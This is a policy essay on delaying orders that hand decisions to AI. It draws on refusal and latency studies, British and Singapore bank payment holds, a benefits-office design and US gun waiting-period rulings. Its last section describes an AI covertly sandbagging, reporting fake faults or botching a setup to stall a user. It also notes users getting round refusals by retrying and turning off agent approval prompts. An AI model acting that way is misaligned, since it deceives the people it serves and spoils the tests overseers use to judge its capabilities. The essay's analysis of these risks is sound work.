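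Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study saw an AI system that could not answer. The benefits manager would face one that could carry out her order but was delaying it, and she might take that more personally. Still, the study shows that people can strongly dislike a single reply without turning against the product.

### What users do after a refusal

When people compare two AI models side by side, they rarely choose one that refuses on ethical grounds. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two replies, models won 36% of comparisons with ordinary replies but only 8% when they refused on ethical grounds. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites these figures from Pasch's study of about 50,000 votes. But a vote takes one click, and the other model's answer is already on the screen.

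Kireyev measured whether users sent another message after a model's first reply, using two public collections of real conversations with 15 models. AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers an almost identical one. He compared these cases to estimate the effect of a refusal without running an experiment.

He had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a group of users. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

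Once Kireyev took the content of requests into account, users of one older model, Koala-13b, were 3 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, a gap that could have been due to chance. A simple comparison gave a gap of 21 points, but people who make risky requests often leave after one reply anyway.

Even the adjusted figures do not measure R. People who stop writing may have dropped the idea or taken it to another chatbot, while those who continue may be trying to get round the refusal. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the messages with any text after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. Blank messages made up 41% of all replies to refusals in that group. They made the model try again, and it often produced what it had just refused. Users who got what they wanted this way did not have to leave, so leakage can be high even when a company appears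 to have lost nobody.

Kireyev also warns that both collections come from research-related websites whose users tend to be enthusiasts and testers. Ordinary customers may give up sooner or never make requests that a model refuses.

A study of a bank's chatbot by Li and colleagues (2020), which Kireyev also cites, comes closer to measuring lost customers. Of the people who abandoned the chatbot for the long term, about 45% did so after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. These figures leave out the people who had the same failures and stayed. For example, if 1,000 people had one failure and 45 of them left, more than 95% stayed. The failures were also breakdowns, not deliberate friction, and customers who gave up on the chatbot could still telephone the bank.

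No public study seems to have followed people from one AI company to another after a refusal or an added step. A company can see that a customer has stopped using its product, but not where they went. Comparing companies does not solve this, because their models also differ in ability, style, speed and cost, as Kireyev points out.

No one has collected that evidence yet, and complaints are a poor substitute because complaining is easy, while leaving means learning a new product, moving files and perhaps paying for another subscription. Some people will be furious but stay, and others will leave without any strong feelings because a rival is slightly quicker. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on web search which found that people tended to click on the faster-loading page even when the content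 was identical.

### Waiting a few seconds for an answer

To test the effect of delay itself, Tan and colleagues gave 240 people three writing or advice tasks and an AI assistant that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start each answer. Every group used the same underlying model.

The wait made no significant difference to how many requests people sent, or to how often they copied an answer or started a new chat. They also did not report significantly more frustration. They rated answers as more thoughtful after 9 seconds (6.09 out of 7) and 20 seconds (6.11) than after 2 seconds (5.76), and as most useful after 9 seconds.

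Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay and described its effect, 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only 7% described frustration, anxiety or disruption, while 14% suspected a technical problem.

These results suggest that short waits don't necessarily drive people away, but the participants had little opportunity to leave. They had agreed to complete a paid study with one assistant, and nobody offered them a faster one. The result for requests also doesn't guarantee that slower systems keep their customers over months of use.

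People rated the AI's answers as more considered when they were delayed, although the delay added nothing to them. Only five people said they had used the time productively, for instance to plan their next question. An unexplained pause meant to make people question their own request could therefore make them trust the system more instead. If the benefits assistant waited 20 seconds before removing the sign-off, the manager might conclude that it had checked the consequences for her.

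Twenty seconds is also far shorter than the delays that could change a considered decision. A person may wait out a twenty-second pause without deciding to, but a week gives them time to look for another product.

### Approval now and regret later

The people most likely to benefit from friction may be pleased by its absence. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for three ways the exchange might disempower users: by leading them to believe something false, to adopt moral judgements that were not really their own, or to hand over personal decisions and actions that ought to reflect their values. An AI system classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read private messages.

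Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder cases were more frequent, especially when people asked about relationships. Some users had the chatbot write every message to a romantic partner and tell them when to send it.

The researchers then looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three dangers, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

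Ratings followed a different pattern when users seemed to have acted on what the chatbot produced. They were well below average when people had delegated an action to it that did not fit their values. Some had sent messages the chatbot drafted and then told it that "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted a false belief still gave higher ratings than average, perhaps because they had not realised it was false.

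The method explains some of the drop in ratings, because the researchers often identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, the results suggest why it is hard to get people to accept friction. They enjoy the help immediately, while any regret comes later and may never reach the company as a rating.

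Competition could make this worse if companies train their models to win immediate approval. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 requests written to draw an assistant into taking over. Choosing the replies it scored highest had little effect on how often the answers were disempowering. Training of this kind may therefore not push models towards taking over, but it does little to prevent it.

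Limited evidence suggests that people judge refusals more kindly over time. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental health conversations, and they gave the long-term psychological effects an average rating of 4.07, compared with 3.49 for the short-term effects. However, 21 of the 53 were mental health professionals, and only 13 of the 32 users said they had experienced such a refusal themselves. Most of the answers were therefore opinions about what refusals do to people, and the survey did not record whether anyone had kept using the chatbot.

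### What keeps leakage low

ICPSR draws the lesson from the gun results that a national or regional waiting period would work better, because fewer counties would have an unrestricted neighbour. Similarly, if every major AI company had to delay the same kinds of order, the manager would gain nothing by changing supplier. A company that adds the delay alone is in a weaker position, as Twitter was when it made retweeting slower and its rivals did not. Even under a common rule, a determined organisation could avoid the delay by running an AI model on its own computers.

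The losses from friction compound, which is another reason to reserve delays for orders that would be hard to undo. Suppose each slowed request drives away 10% of the remaining customers for good. After ten slowed requests, about 35 of every 100 customers are left. If the company slows only one of those ten requests, 90 are left.

People say they are more willing to stay when they are given a reason. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, adding a reason to a refusal raised the average willingness to keep using the chatbot from 2.51 to 3.30. When Tan and colleagues' participants had no explanation, they supplied their own, and some blamed a fault. If the benefits assistant told the manager that it delays every order that removes human review, and gave the date hers would take effect, she would at least know that it was working properly and that she would get what she asked for. She could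 also judge whether the reason was a good one.

How hard it is to switch also matters, as it probably did for WhatsApp's forwarding limits. A city office may have a contract with its AI supplier and years of records connected to the assistant, so the manager is less likely to leave over one delay than someone using a free chatbot at home. But the difficulty of switching also keeps people who have good reasons to leave. Low leakage is a sign that friction slows people effectively, but it doesn't show whether slowing them does any good.

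People can also avoid a delay without leaving for a rival. Many users of coding agents turned off the approval prompts. The manager may be able to remove the sign-off herself in a few minutes through the office software's settings. If so, a delay in the assistant would do almost nothing to slow her, even if she would never switch to a rival. The delay would have to be in the office software, where it would apply to anyone who changed the setting, with or without an AI system's help.

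## How a delay on handing decisions to AI could work

A delay in the benefits office's software would slow anyone who tried to remove the caseworkers' sign-off, but someone would have to decide which changes it covers, how long it lasts and what happens when it ends. The design below is only a proposal for AI, but banks already use a similar delay for payments that look like scams, under rules that specify the same details.

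### How banks hold a risky payment

In many scams, the fraudster persuades the victim to send the money themselves. The bank then receives an order from the real customer for a payment they are entitled to make. Refusing every odd-looking payment would block many genuine ones. A hold gives the bank or the customer time to check.

In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) allows a bank to delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the payment results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. If the customer orders the payment on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish those grounds and to tell the customer about the delay, the reasons and anything it needs from them. It can hold the payment until the end of Friday at the latest, and only so that it can contact the customer or others, such as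 the police, and decide whether to go ahead. The bank owes the customer any charges or interest that the delay causes.

Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank should not treat a payment as suspicious merely because it is unusual. The bank must also release a delayed payment as soon as it has cleared it, instead of routinely waiting until the fourth day.

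The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) describes Singapore's rule, which covers accounts with at least S$50,000 at the seven major retail banks. If a digital payment would bring withdrawals over 24 hours to more than half of the balance, the bank either rejects it or holds it for 24 hours, and does the same with later payments. For example, if a customer with S$100,000 makes three transfers of S$20,000 in one afternoon, the first two go through, but the third would bring the total to 60%, so the bank rejects or holds it. The customer can cancel a held payment during the wait; otherwise, the bank sends the money.

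Customers who need to make an urgent payment can verify it at a branch, at a cash machine or by telephone, depending on the bank. According to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, they cannot opt out beforehand because the rule applies across the industry. The Association of Banks in Singapore says they also cannot approve particular recipients in advance.

DBS, a Singapore bank, also delays changes that expand what an account can do, which is closer to what the benefits manager wants. Mothership's *DBS to introduce 12-hour waiting time to increase transfer limits* (2026) reports that from 7 March 2026, customers would have to wait 12 hours after adding a recipient or raising a transfer limit. The bank alerts customers through their registered contact details during the wait, according to Fintech News Singapore. Changes to those contact details also take 12 hours, which should make it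 harder for a thief to redirect the alerts first.

### What the holds have achieved

There is little evidence on how well any of this works. According to HM Treasury's *Payments* (2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, the department does not collect data on British banks' power to delay payments. The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to record the grounds, length and outcome of each delay, so the banks may have these figures.

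Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) studied a related British rule, which began in the same month and makes banks reimburse eligible victims. In its first year, the monthly value of scams sent through Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system, was about 21% lower than in 2023. The evaluation did not cover the payment-delay law. Banks were also improving their monitoring, adding warnings and hiring specialist teams, so the delays may explain much of the fall or almost none of it.

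Even the fall depends on how the scams are counted. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that they rose by 19% in 2025. It dates a scam to when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it to when the victim sends the money and leaves out losses that victims took more than six months to report.

The evaluation also offers some evidence on leakage when a whole industry adds friction at once. Banks interrupted more payments, mainly the riskier ones, yet use of Faster Payments kept growing. Fraudsters seem to have moved elsewhere more readily than ordinary customers. Losses from international scams, which the reimbursement rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and most people Frontier Economics consulted thought some fraud had shifted to other kinds of payment.

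In Singapore, scam losses fell by 17.9%, from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore scam, cybercrime cases fall 17.9 pct in H1* (2026). The hold began between those two periods, but losses had already fallen by 12.6% in the year before it. The number of scams also fell by 14.4%. The average loss fell by only about 4%, from roughly S$25,500 to S$24,400, and it should have dropped sharply if the hold were stopping many large transfers. This is a crude test, because a few very large scams can move the average and the hold does not cover small accounts or slow withdrawals, but it shows no sign of a large effect.

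A 24-hour wait has clear limits in these cases. *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026) reports that eight in ten Singapore victims handed over the money themselves. Someone who has trusted a fraudster for months will probably still trust them a day later. In Britain, firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that such customers may simply pay through another provider if their bank refuses. The firms wanted to use the delay to talk customers out of the payment, and the regulator confirmed that they could. Frontier Economics found that specialist teams at banks already speak to customers in high-risk cases, a practice the industry calls "breaking the spell".

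Singapore has a stronger measure, the restriction order, which has required victims to apply for each withdrawal. The government had issued only 12 by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026).

### Which orders should trigger a delay

In the benefits office, the proposal would delay changes in who makes decisions and leave other uses of AI alone. If the manager asks the assistant to summarise claims or draft letters, it does so immediately. The delay applies to removing a human sign-off or granting standing authority, which lets an AI system act without asking until someone withdraws the permission. It also applies to changes that would be hard to reverse, such as deleting the screens caseworkers use to decide claims.

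*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate decisions may still keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Changes that would take these away are most worth delaying because they are harder to reverse.

These triggers resemble Singapore's more than Britain's, because software can detect them without judging anyone's motives. Under a rule based on suspicion, the assistant would have to guess whether the manager had thought her order through. But simple triggers also catch harmless cases. Mondo Visione carries an official reply to a bank customer who wanted an exemption for transfers to his own accounts at other banks. Singapore's banks may hold these transfers anyway, because they cannot see who owns an account at another bank. Similarly, the office software might delay the removal of a sign-off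 that duplicated another check, because it had no record of the other check.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind offer another way to choose triggers. They propose rules for how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another. They worry about the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. A chain of agents with wide zones could pass on a harmful request because no single step broke a rule. The researchers therefore want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question or refer to a person.

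They also want some "cognitive friction" for the people who oversee AI systems, such as having to justify a decision or step in by hand. But they warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests stop examining them. They suggest letting tasks run smoothly when the stakes or uncertainty are low, and requiring more effort when uncertainty rises or something unexpected happens.

The paper proposes this approach without testing it, though the warning fits research on habituation to approval prompts. In the benefits office, high stakes alone would also need to trigger friction. The manager's order is clear and its immediate effect is predictable, so a system that added friction only under uncertainty might let it through.

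### Length, default, notice and waiver

Five working days is a reasonable starting length because it gives caseworkers and senior officials time to read a notice, discuss it and reply. This number is a guess, as the three days in America's doorstep rule largely were. An office could shorten the delay if replies usually came sooner. As in Britain, the delay should end early once the people who need to check the order have checked it.

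The default should depend on which mistake would cost more. Let q be the share of delayed orders that are mistaken. Let H be the harm if a mistaken order takes effect because nobody attended to it, and D the cost if a sound order lapses for the same reason. If people are equally likely to neglect both kinds, it is better for neglected orders to lapse when

q × H > (1 − q) × D.

If one order in ten is mistaken, H has to be more than nine times D, which seems plausible here. When a sound order lapses, the manager will notice within days that the backlog is not shrinking and can give it again. A mistaken handover could run for a year before anyone counted the claimants it had wrongly turned down. Singapore's banks chose the opposite default, which makes sense if nearly all the payments they hold are genuine.

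The software should notify the caseworkers and the manager's superior on the day the manager gives the order. The notice should state what will change and when, why the manager ordered it, and where to send an objection. The British rules on notifying the customer are a good model for the content, but they are designed to inform the person who gave the order, whereas here the caseworkers and the superior most need to know.

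Deciding who can waive the delay is harder. If the manager can waive it herself, it becomes one more approval prompt. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes three levels of control over a commercial AI system: the vendor trains the model, the organisation configures it, and the user writes requests. Organisations can adjust the system within the vendor's limits but cannot relax those limits. The paper is about the recommendations a model will give, but a delay could be set at any of these levels.

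A delay that only the vendor could waive would put a software company in charge of how a city runs its offices. The middle level seems best, with the city setting the rule and a named official outside the benefits office able to waive it. Britain similarly lets larger businesses agree with their bank that the payment-delay rules will not apply to them. But the organisations under the most pressure to automate may be the first to opt out. Tomašev and colleagues foresee this risk among AI agents that compete on speed and price, and want compulsory checks for some kinds of task, such as financial transactions.

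The software should record who gave the order and why, who received the notice, any objections, how long the delay lasted, whether anyone waived it, and the outcome. The city could then count how many orders people withdrew.

The table compares the two banking rules, which are in force, with the proposal for the office.

| | British payment hold | Singapore payment hold | Proposal for the benefits office |
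|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | More than half the balance leaving within 24 hours | A human sign-off removed, standing authority granted, or a change that is hard to reverse |
| Length | Until the end of the fourth business day at most | 24 hours | Five working days, or less once the checks are complete |
| If nobody acts | The bank must decide | The bank sends the money | The order lapses |
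| Who hears about it | The customer | The customer | The manager, the caseworkers and her superior |
| Who can shorten or waive it | The bank, once it has cleared the payment; larger businesses can opt out by agreement | The customer, by verifying an urgent payment with the bank | A named official outside the office |

### Confirmation, expiry and a second person

One way an office could build in the delay is wait-then-confirm, where it asks the manager again after a week. This may stop an impulsive order but not one she has planned for months.

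With authority that expires, the AI system starts deciding claims soon after she asks. Its permission runs out after, say, 90 days unless she renews it, and the caseworkers' sign-off then returns. She waits less at the start, so she has less reason to look for a rival product. By the renewal date, the office will also know how many claimants have appealed and how many of them won, information that a waiting period cannot provide.

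For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving an AI agent access only for the duration of the task and automatically revoking that access if the agent begins to behave suspiciously. In long chains of agents, they suggest points at which an agent must either accept full liability for what happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for fresh authority.

One weakness of expiry is that people may renew out of habit. If each quarterly review had a 30% chance of catching a bad arrangement, four reviews would catch it 76% of the time. If habit halved that chance, they would catch it 48% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that renewals should be rare and that the person who decides should see the results.

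The other weakness is that expiry achieves nothing if nobody is left who can take the work back. If the office has dismissed its caseworkers by day 90, the manager has to renew the AI system's authority or stop paying claims. The office would have to keep some people in practice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI system would otherwise do, to keep up their skills. In an office with 1,000 claims a week, sending a random 50 to caseworkers would also show whether the AI system was deciding similar claims differently from them.

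Handing over authority in stages could also help. Singapore's banks do this on a small scale by blocking certain activities for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, as CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud* explains. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents with a poor or short record should face spending caps and compulsory oversight, while those with a good reputation work with little intervention. That protects the office from an unreliable system but doesn't address Kulveit and colleagues' worry, because a system that never made a mistake would only earn full authority sooner.

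The remaining design involves another person. A second approver, such as the manager's superior, has to agree before the order takes effect. A weaker version notifies those affected, in this case the caseworkers, who can object but not block the order. Tomašev and colleagues include third-party authorisation among their safeguards for high-stakes permissions. They also warn against adding a person merely to take the blame, without real control over the outcome.

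A second approver can become careless too, as the code reviewers Yu and colleagues followed may have done. A superior who sees two handover requests a year is more likely to read them properly than one who sees two a day.

| Design | If the order was impulsive | If the manager had planned it for months | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait-then-confirm | She may let it lapse | She confirms it | Little effect on settled choices |
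| Authority that expires | It takes effect, but ends unless she renews it | She sees the results before renewing | Renewal by habit, or nobody left to take the work back |
| Second approver | Another person can stop it | Another person can stop it | The approver may face the same pressure |
| Notice to those affected | Others can warn her | Others can raise what she missed | Nobody may have to listen |

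For the benefits office, the best combination is probably notice and a second approver at the start, followed by authority that expires. Wait-then-confirm adds little once another person has to approve the order, although asking the manager again on the same day takes almost no effort.

### Pressure that is still there next week

The most serious objection to a delay is that cooling-off periods work on temporary states of mind, while the pressure to hand decisions to AI comes from cost and competition. The manager's backlog will be just as long next Monday, and the neighbouring city will still be clearing its claims faster, so she will probably give the same order again.

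This is a valid argument against relying on the wait alone. Bank holds have the same problem when victims still believe the fraudster. A delay on planned handovers has to rely on people other than the one who ordered the handover.

Suppose a manager gives 100 orders that are carefully planned but mistaken. Waiting might lead the manager to drop two of them. If the notice reaches somebody who can see the mistake in 60% of the rest, and half of those people can get the order stopped, the delay prevents about 31 of the mistakes. It prevents only two if nobody has to answer objections.

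Such objections are useful only if the people who receive the notice know something the manager does not, or stand to lose something she does not. For example, a caseworker may know that the claim form confuses people with irregular earnings, and that she has to phone them to correct their answers. An AI system that reads only the form would turn them down. Someone must also have a duty to consider what the caseworker says and the freedom to act on it. If the superior has already promised the city council savings from staff cuts, that freedom may not exist in practice.

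Caseworkers also have jobs to protect, so they may oppose sound handovers as firmly as bad ones. The approver therefore has to weigh their reasons rather than count their objections. If the city still wants to go ahead after everyone has been heard, a one-off delay can do no more. Any remaining protection comes from the expiry date and from keeping caseworkers in practice at making the decisions themselves.

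Steady pressure to automate makes a single delay easier to tolerate. If automation would save the office money every working day, a delay of five working days would cost it about 2% of the first year's savings (5 ÷ 250). Keeping a person on every claim would cost far more, so a permanent requirement would give the manager much more reason to change supplier than a one-off delay would, though it would also do much more to preserve human control.

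### Handovers too small to notice

A manager could hand over the claims a little at a time, either to avoid the delay or simply out of caution. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem in security, where someone splits a harmful project into tasks that each look innocent, so the harm becomes visible only when somebody looks at the tasks together.

Singapore's hold deals with this by adding up withdrawals over 24 hours. But a customer who moves 40% of the remaining balance each day never crosses the 50% threshold, and after two days an account that began with S$100,000 is down to S$36,000, too little for the rule to cover. Banks have other checks for such cases, and fraudsters are usually in a hurry. A handover to AI can take a year, so a rule that only adds up changes over 24 hours could miss it.

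The office's software should therefore measure the total shift from the last level that somebody approved, however long ago that was. Say the manager moves 2% of all claims to the AI system every week. A rule that delays any shift of more than 10 percentage points within four weeks would never take effect, because she moves only 8 points in that time, and after 50 weeks the AI system would decide every claim. If the software measures from the last approved level, the total reaches 12 points in the sixth week and the delay begins. Each approval sets a new starting point, so the whole handover would need about eight reviews.

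Counting claims can still miss a loss of control. The office could still have a caseworker sign off on every claim but cut the time for each from ten minutes to one. Caseworkers would then officially decide 100% of claims but in practice approve whatever the AI system suggested. To detect this, the software could also track how long caseworkers spend on each claim and how often they overrule the AI, and count a sharp fall in either towards the threshold.

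A total for one office also leaves out changes elsewhere. The city could add up the changes across its departments because it owns the records, but nobody can do the same for a whole economy, which is the scale that concerns Kulveit and colleagues. A cumulative threshold can prevent one organisation from drifting into a handover it never decided on, but many organisations could still each approve their own.

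### When waiting does harm

Some handovers are urgent. Suppose a flood damages several thousand homes and the office receives a month's claims in two days. If caseworkers can decide 100 claims a day and the AI system could decide 400, a delay of five working days means 1,500 households, some with nowhere to live, wait longer for a decision.

Both banking rules let a genuine payment go through early, and British banks must cover the direct costs of a delay. But the Financial Conduct Authority interprets this duty narrowly, so a customer who misses a profitable investment is not compensated for it. Honest customers therefore bear part of the cost of a delay. In the benefits office, the burden would fall on claimants, who did not give the order and cannot waive the delay.

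Tomašev and colleagues note that urgent situations require immediate responses planned in advance. The city could set its emergency rule before any flood. A named official, reachable by phone at any hour, could let the AI system start immediately and run for three days. It could approve claims during that time but not reject them, because a mistaken payment is usually easier to correct than a family's week without shelter. Doubtful claims would go to the caseworkers, who would have more time for them. The ordinary delay would still apply to any permanent change.

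An emergency route is also the easiest way to get around a delay, because almost any backlog can look like an emergency to the person responsible for it. If the records showed that managers had used the emergency route for 40 of their last 50 delayed orders, that would mean either that the trigger was catching too many urgent cases or that people had learned to call everything urgent. The three-day limit would contain the harm in the meantime, as long as the official needed a second person's approval to extend it.

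## Whether an AI may slow the people it serves

An emergency route makes a delay easier to bear, but it does not settle whether anyone was entitled to impose the delay. The benefits manager has the authority to remove the caseworkers' sign-off. A five-day delay might only set a condition on how she uses that authority, or it might take it away for five days.

American courts have faced the same question about guns. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the government may make gun buyers wait, and neither based its decision on whether waiting periods save lives.

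### Seven days in New Mexico

In May 2024 New Mexico began making most gun buyers wait seven days. On the day the rule took effect, Samuel Ortega, a retired law enforcement officer who already owned several guns, paid for a handgun and passed the background check immediately, but the dealer still had to keep the gun for a week. He and another buyer, Rebecca Scott, sued the state.

In August 2025 the Tenth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, sided with them two to one. The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right to "keep and bear Arms". Judge Tymkovich (2025) reasoned for the majority in *Ortega v. Grisham* that people cannot keep guns they cannot acquire, just as a free press needs the right to acquire a printing press. On this view even a short wait burdens the right. He compared the wait to a one-week cooling-off period for publishing news stories, which the courts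 would strike down.

He objected mainly that the law treated every buyer as dangerous without assessing any of them. Early American laws against carrying or using guns while drunk also restricted people only temporarily, but New Mexico's law made sober buyers wait too. It exempted some groups, such as police officers and concealed-carry permit holders, but not buyers in immediate danger.

Tymkovich conceded in a footnote that courts have accepted waiting periods for abortion, sterilisation and assisted suicide, and notice requirements for parades and marriage licences. But he argued that those delays still burden people's rights, and that courts are sceptical of delays that allow no exceptions, even in an emergency.

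The evidence on deaths mattered little because of how American courts now judge gun laws. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Bruen*, a law that restricts conduct covered by the Second Amendment has to resemble the country's historical gun laws. Tymkovich found that until the 1990s, no state required a wait longer than a background check needed. The trial judge had found that the law would probably save about 37 lives a year, and the buyers did not contest this on appeal. The majority accepted that the law might reduce impulsive violence but held that the injury to constitutional rights outweighed that benefit.

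Judge Matheson, who disagreed with Tymkovich, called the wait a modest delay on buying a gun. The same court had recently upheld a Colorado law that stops people under 21 from buying one. A 20-year-old in Colorado can qualify only by waiting, usually for much longer than a week.

### Three days in Maine

Maine adopted a 72-hour wait for gun purchases after a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston in 2023. A trial judge suspended the law, but the First Circuit restored it in April 2026 in *Beckwith v. Frey*. The court held that the Second Amendment covers having and carrying guns, while Maine's law governs the earlier step of taking delivery. The decision was unanimous, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *First Circuit Upholds 72-Hour Waiting Period Law*.

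The First Circuit distinguished delaying a gun purchase from denying it. In *Bruen*, the Supreme Court had struck down a New York system that let officials refuse a carry permit to anyone who did not show a special need. It had not objected to systems that give a permit to everyone who meets fixed requirements, even though the paperwork takes time. The First Circuit thought Maine's wait was more like these systems because every eligible buyer eventually gets the gun. It therefore called the wait a burden on the right but not an infringement of it.

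The court also noted that Maine's law had exceptions and that federal law already allows a delay of the same length for a background check. A wait could still be unlawful if the state used it abusively. The Supreme Court's examples of abuse in carry permitting are long processing times and very high fees.

The law professor George Mocsary objects that this reasoning would permit a wait of any length, and even a ban on buying guns. Bloomberg Government's *US Law Week April 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) quotes him saying that "a right delayed is a right denied". He overstates the problem, because the First Circuit kept the limit on abuse and accepted that people who could not acquire guns could not keep them. But the court did not say when a wait becomes abusive, so a state considering 30 days would have little guidance. Tymkovich's approach is clearer, but it leaves little room to treat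 a three-day wait differently from a three-month one.

### Where the two cases stand

The Tenth Circuit refused in December 2025 to rehear the case over New Mexico's waiting period for gun purchases, and the trial judge entered a final judgment against the law on 27 August 2026, according to The Shooting Wire's *New Mexico Waiting Period Law Struck Down in NRA Legal Challenge* (2026). The state kept enforcing the wait against everyone except the people who had sued, and gun groups brought a second case. On 19 November the Second Amendment Foundation, one of those groups, announced that the state had agreed to stop, according to JPFO's *NEW MEXICO AGREES TO HALT ENFORCEMENT OF FIREARMS PURCHASE WAITING PERIOD* (2026). Five days later the gun-rights writer Cam Edwards reported in *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* (2026) that a federal court had halted the wait.

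Maine's 72-hour waiting period remains in force. The Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge on 19 October 2026 (Andrews 2026, *Supreme Court won’t hear challenge to Maine’s 72-hour waiting period*), but that does not mean it endorsed the law. The case continues in the trial court (Edwards 2026, *Supreme Court Turns Away Challenge to Maine's Waiting Period Law*), and the two appeals courts still disagree.

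### How much a wait takes away

The rulings don't determine whether a software delay is lawful, because the manager has no constitutional right to rearrange an office and the company that supplies her assistant is not a government. Their reasoning is still useful because the judges identified what makes a delay mild or severe.

The harm a delay does depends largely on how soon the person needs what they asked for. A seven-day wait takes away about 0.1% of the time (7 ÷ 7,300) for someone who will own a gun for 20 years, but someone who fears an attack tonight loses all the protection they wanted. Andrea Beckwith, who brought the Maine case, runs a school that teaches self-defence to victims of domestic violence. She complained that the law stops her from helping women in immediate danger to arm themselves. A Maine coalition against domestic violence supported the law, telling legislators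 that an attacker is more likely to turn a gun on the victim than the victim is to use it successfully, and that its services could keep people safe during the 72-hour wait. The two sides disagree about whether a gun would help, but both treat the wait as the period of danger.

A delay is close to a mild condition if it has a fixed end, the person then gets everything they asked for, and anyone who cannot wait has another route. It is a partial denial if the need passes before the wait ends. The manager's permanent handover will be worth almost as much to her next week, but permission to use the AI system during a flood may be worth nothing by then.

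### Help for a few, trouble for everyone

The case for asymmetric paternalism accepts that some people will bear a cost they did not need to bear. In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Colin Camerer and colleagues propose that a rule is worthwhile if

p × B − (1 − p) × C − I + Δπ > 0.

Here p is the share of people who would otherwise make a mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, and C is the cost to each of the others. I is the cost of running the rule, and Δπ is the change in companies' profits.

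Suppose five buyers in 100 would make a mistake that costs them €1,000, and a short wait prevents it. The wait costs each of the other 95 buyers €10 in inconvenience. Leaving out the last two terms, the rule saves €5,000 and costs €950. If the same wait also requires a second journey, raising the cost to each of the 95 to €60, the rule costs €5,700 and does more harm than good.

The second version is what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls sludge, friction that is excessive or unjustified, such as needless forms, queues and repeat visits. Sunstein accepts that some friction protects people from acting recklessly, but he objects to burdens that nobody has weighed against their benefits. Nancy Coshow, one of the people who sued in Maine, passed her background check immediately but had to drive 80 miles twice within three days, once to buy a handgun and once to collect it. If the time to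 reflect is what prevents deaths, the second drive burdened her without making anyone safer.

Friction also burdens some people more than others, which an average doesn't show. Sunstein stresses that sludge most harms people who are poor, ill, elderly or disabled, because they have the least time, money and energy to deal with it. An average cost of €60 per buyer might mean €20 for someone who lives near the shop and a lost day's wages for someone who doesn't. If an AI product requires a second approver, a large city can easily provide one, but the manager of a two-person charity may have nobody to ask.

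The same delay of five working days in the benefits office could therefore be either kind of friction. If the software notifies the caseworkers itself and someone reads their replies, the manager has almost nothing to do and the city may learn of a mistake. If she has to fill in a form that nobody reads, the claimants wait just as long and no one is better informed.

### Open delay and hidden slowness

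An assistant that delays openly tells the manager that her order is on hold, why, until when, and whom to ask if she thinks the hold is wrong. It could instead delay covertly and let her believe that it is doing as she asked, for example by reporting a technical problem that does not exist, working slowly on purpose, or setting up the new system badly so that the office goes back to caseworkers. Deliberately doing worse than one could is called sandbagging.

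New Mexico argued that its waiting period was no worse than the delivery times buyers put up with before modern shipping. Tymkovich answered that the Constitution does not forbid delays caused by distance and ordinary commerce, but that a delay the government creates can be challenged. An AI that secretly slows its work also creates a delay, but disguises it as an ordinary one. The manager cannot appeal against a hold she does not know about, and she may make other decisions based on false information, such as telling the city council that the AI system is too slow for the work.

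A covert delay might please customers more than an open one, because people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment did not seem to notice when a chatbot held information back. A company that relied on user ratings could therefore come to prefer hidden underperformance without realizing it was deceiving anyone.

The greater damage is to people's control over the AI system. Suppose the city tests an AI system on 200 old claims before trusting it, and the system gets 120 right. If the system always does its best, the city has learned that it is not good enough. If it sometimes underperforms when it disapproves of a task, the city cannot tell whether the score reflects inability or unwillingness. The same doubt would apply to safety tests, where developers need to know what a model can do. Developers would also find it harder to correct a model that hides its disagreement, because its deliberate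 choices would appear in the records as errors and delays. A good motive does not remove the problem, because people cannot tell from the outside whether a model is deceiving them to protect caseworkers or for a worse reason.

### What AI companies' rules allow

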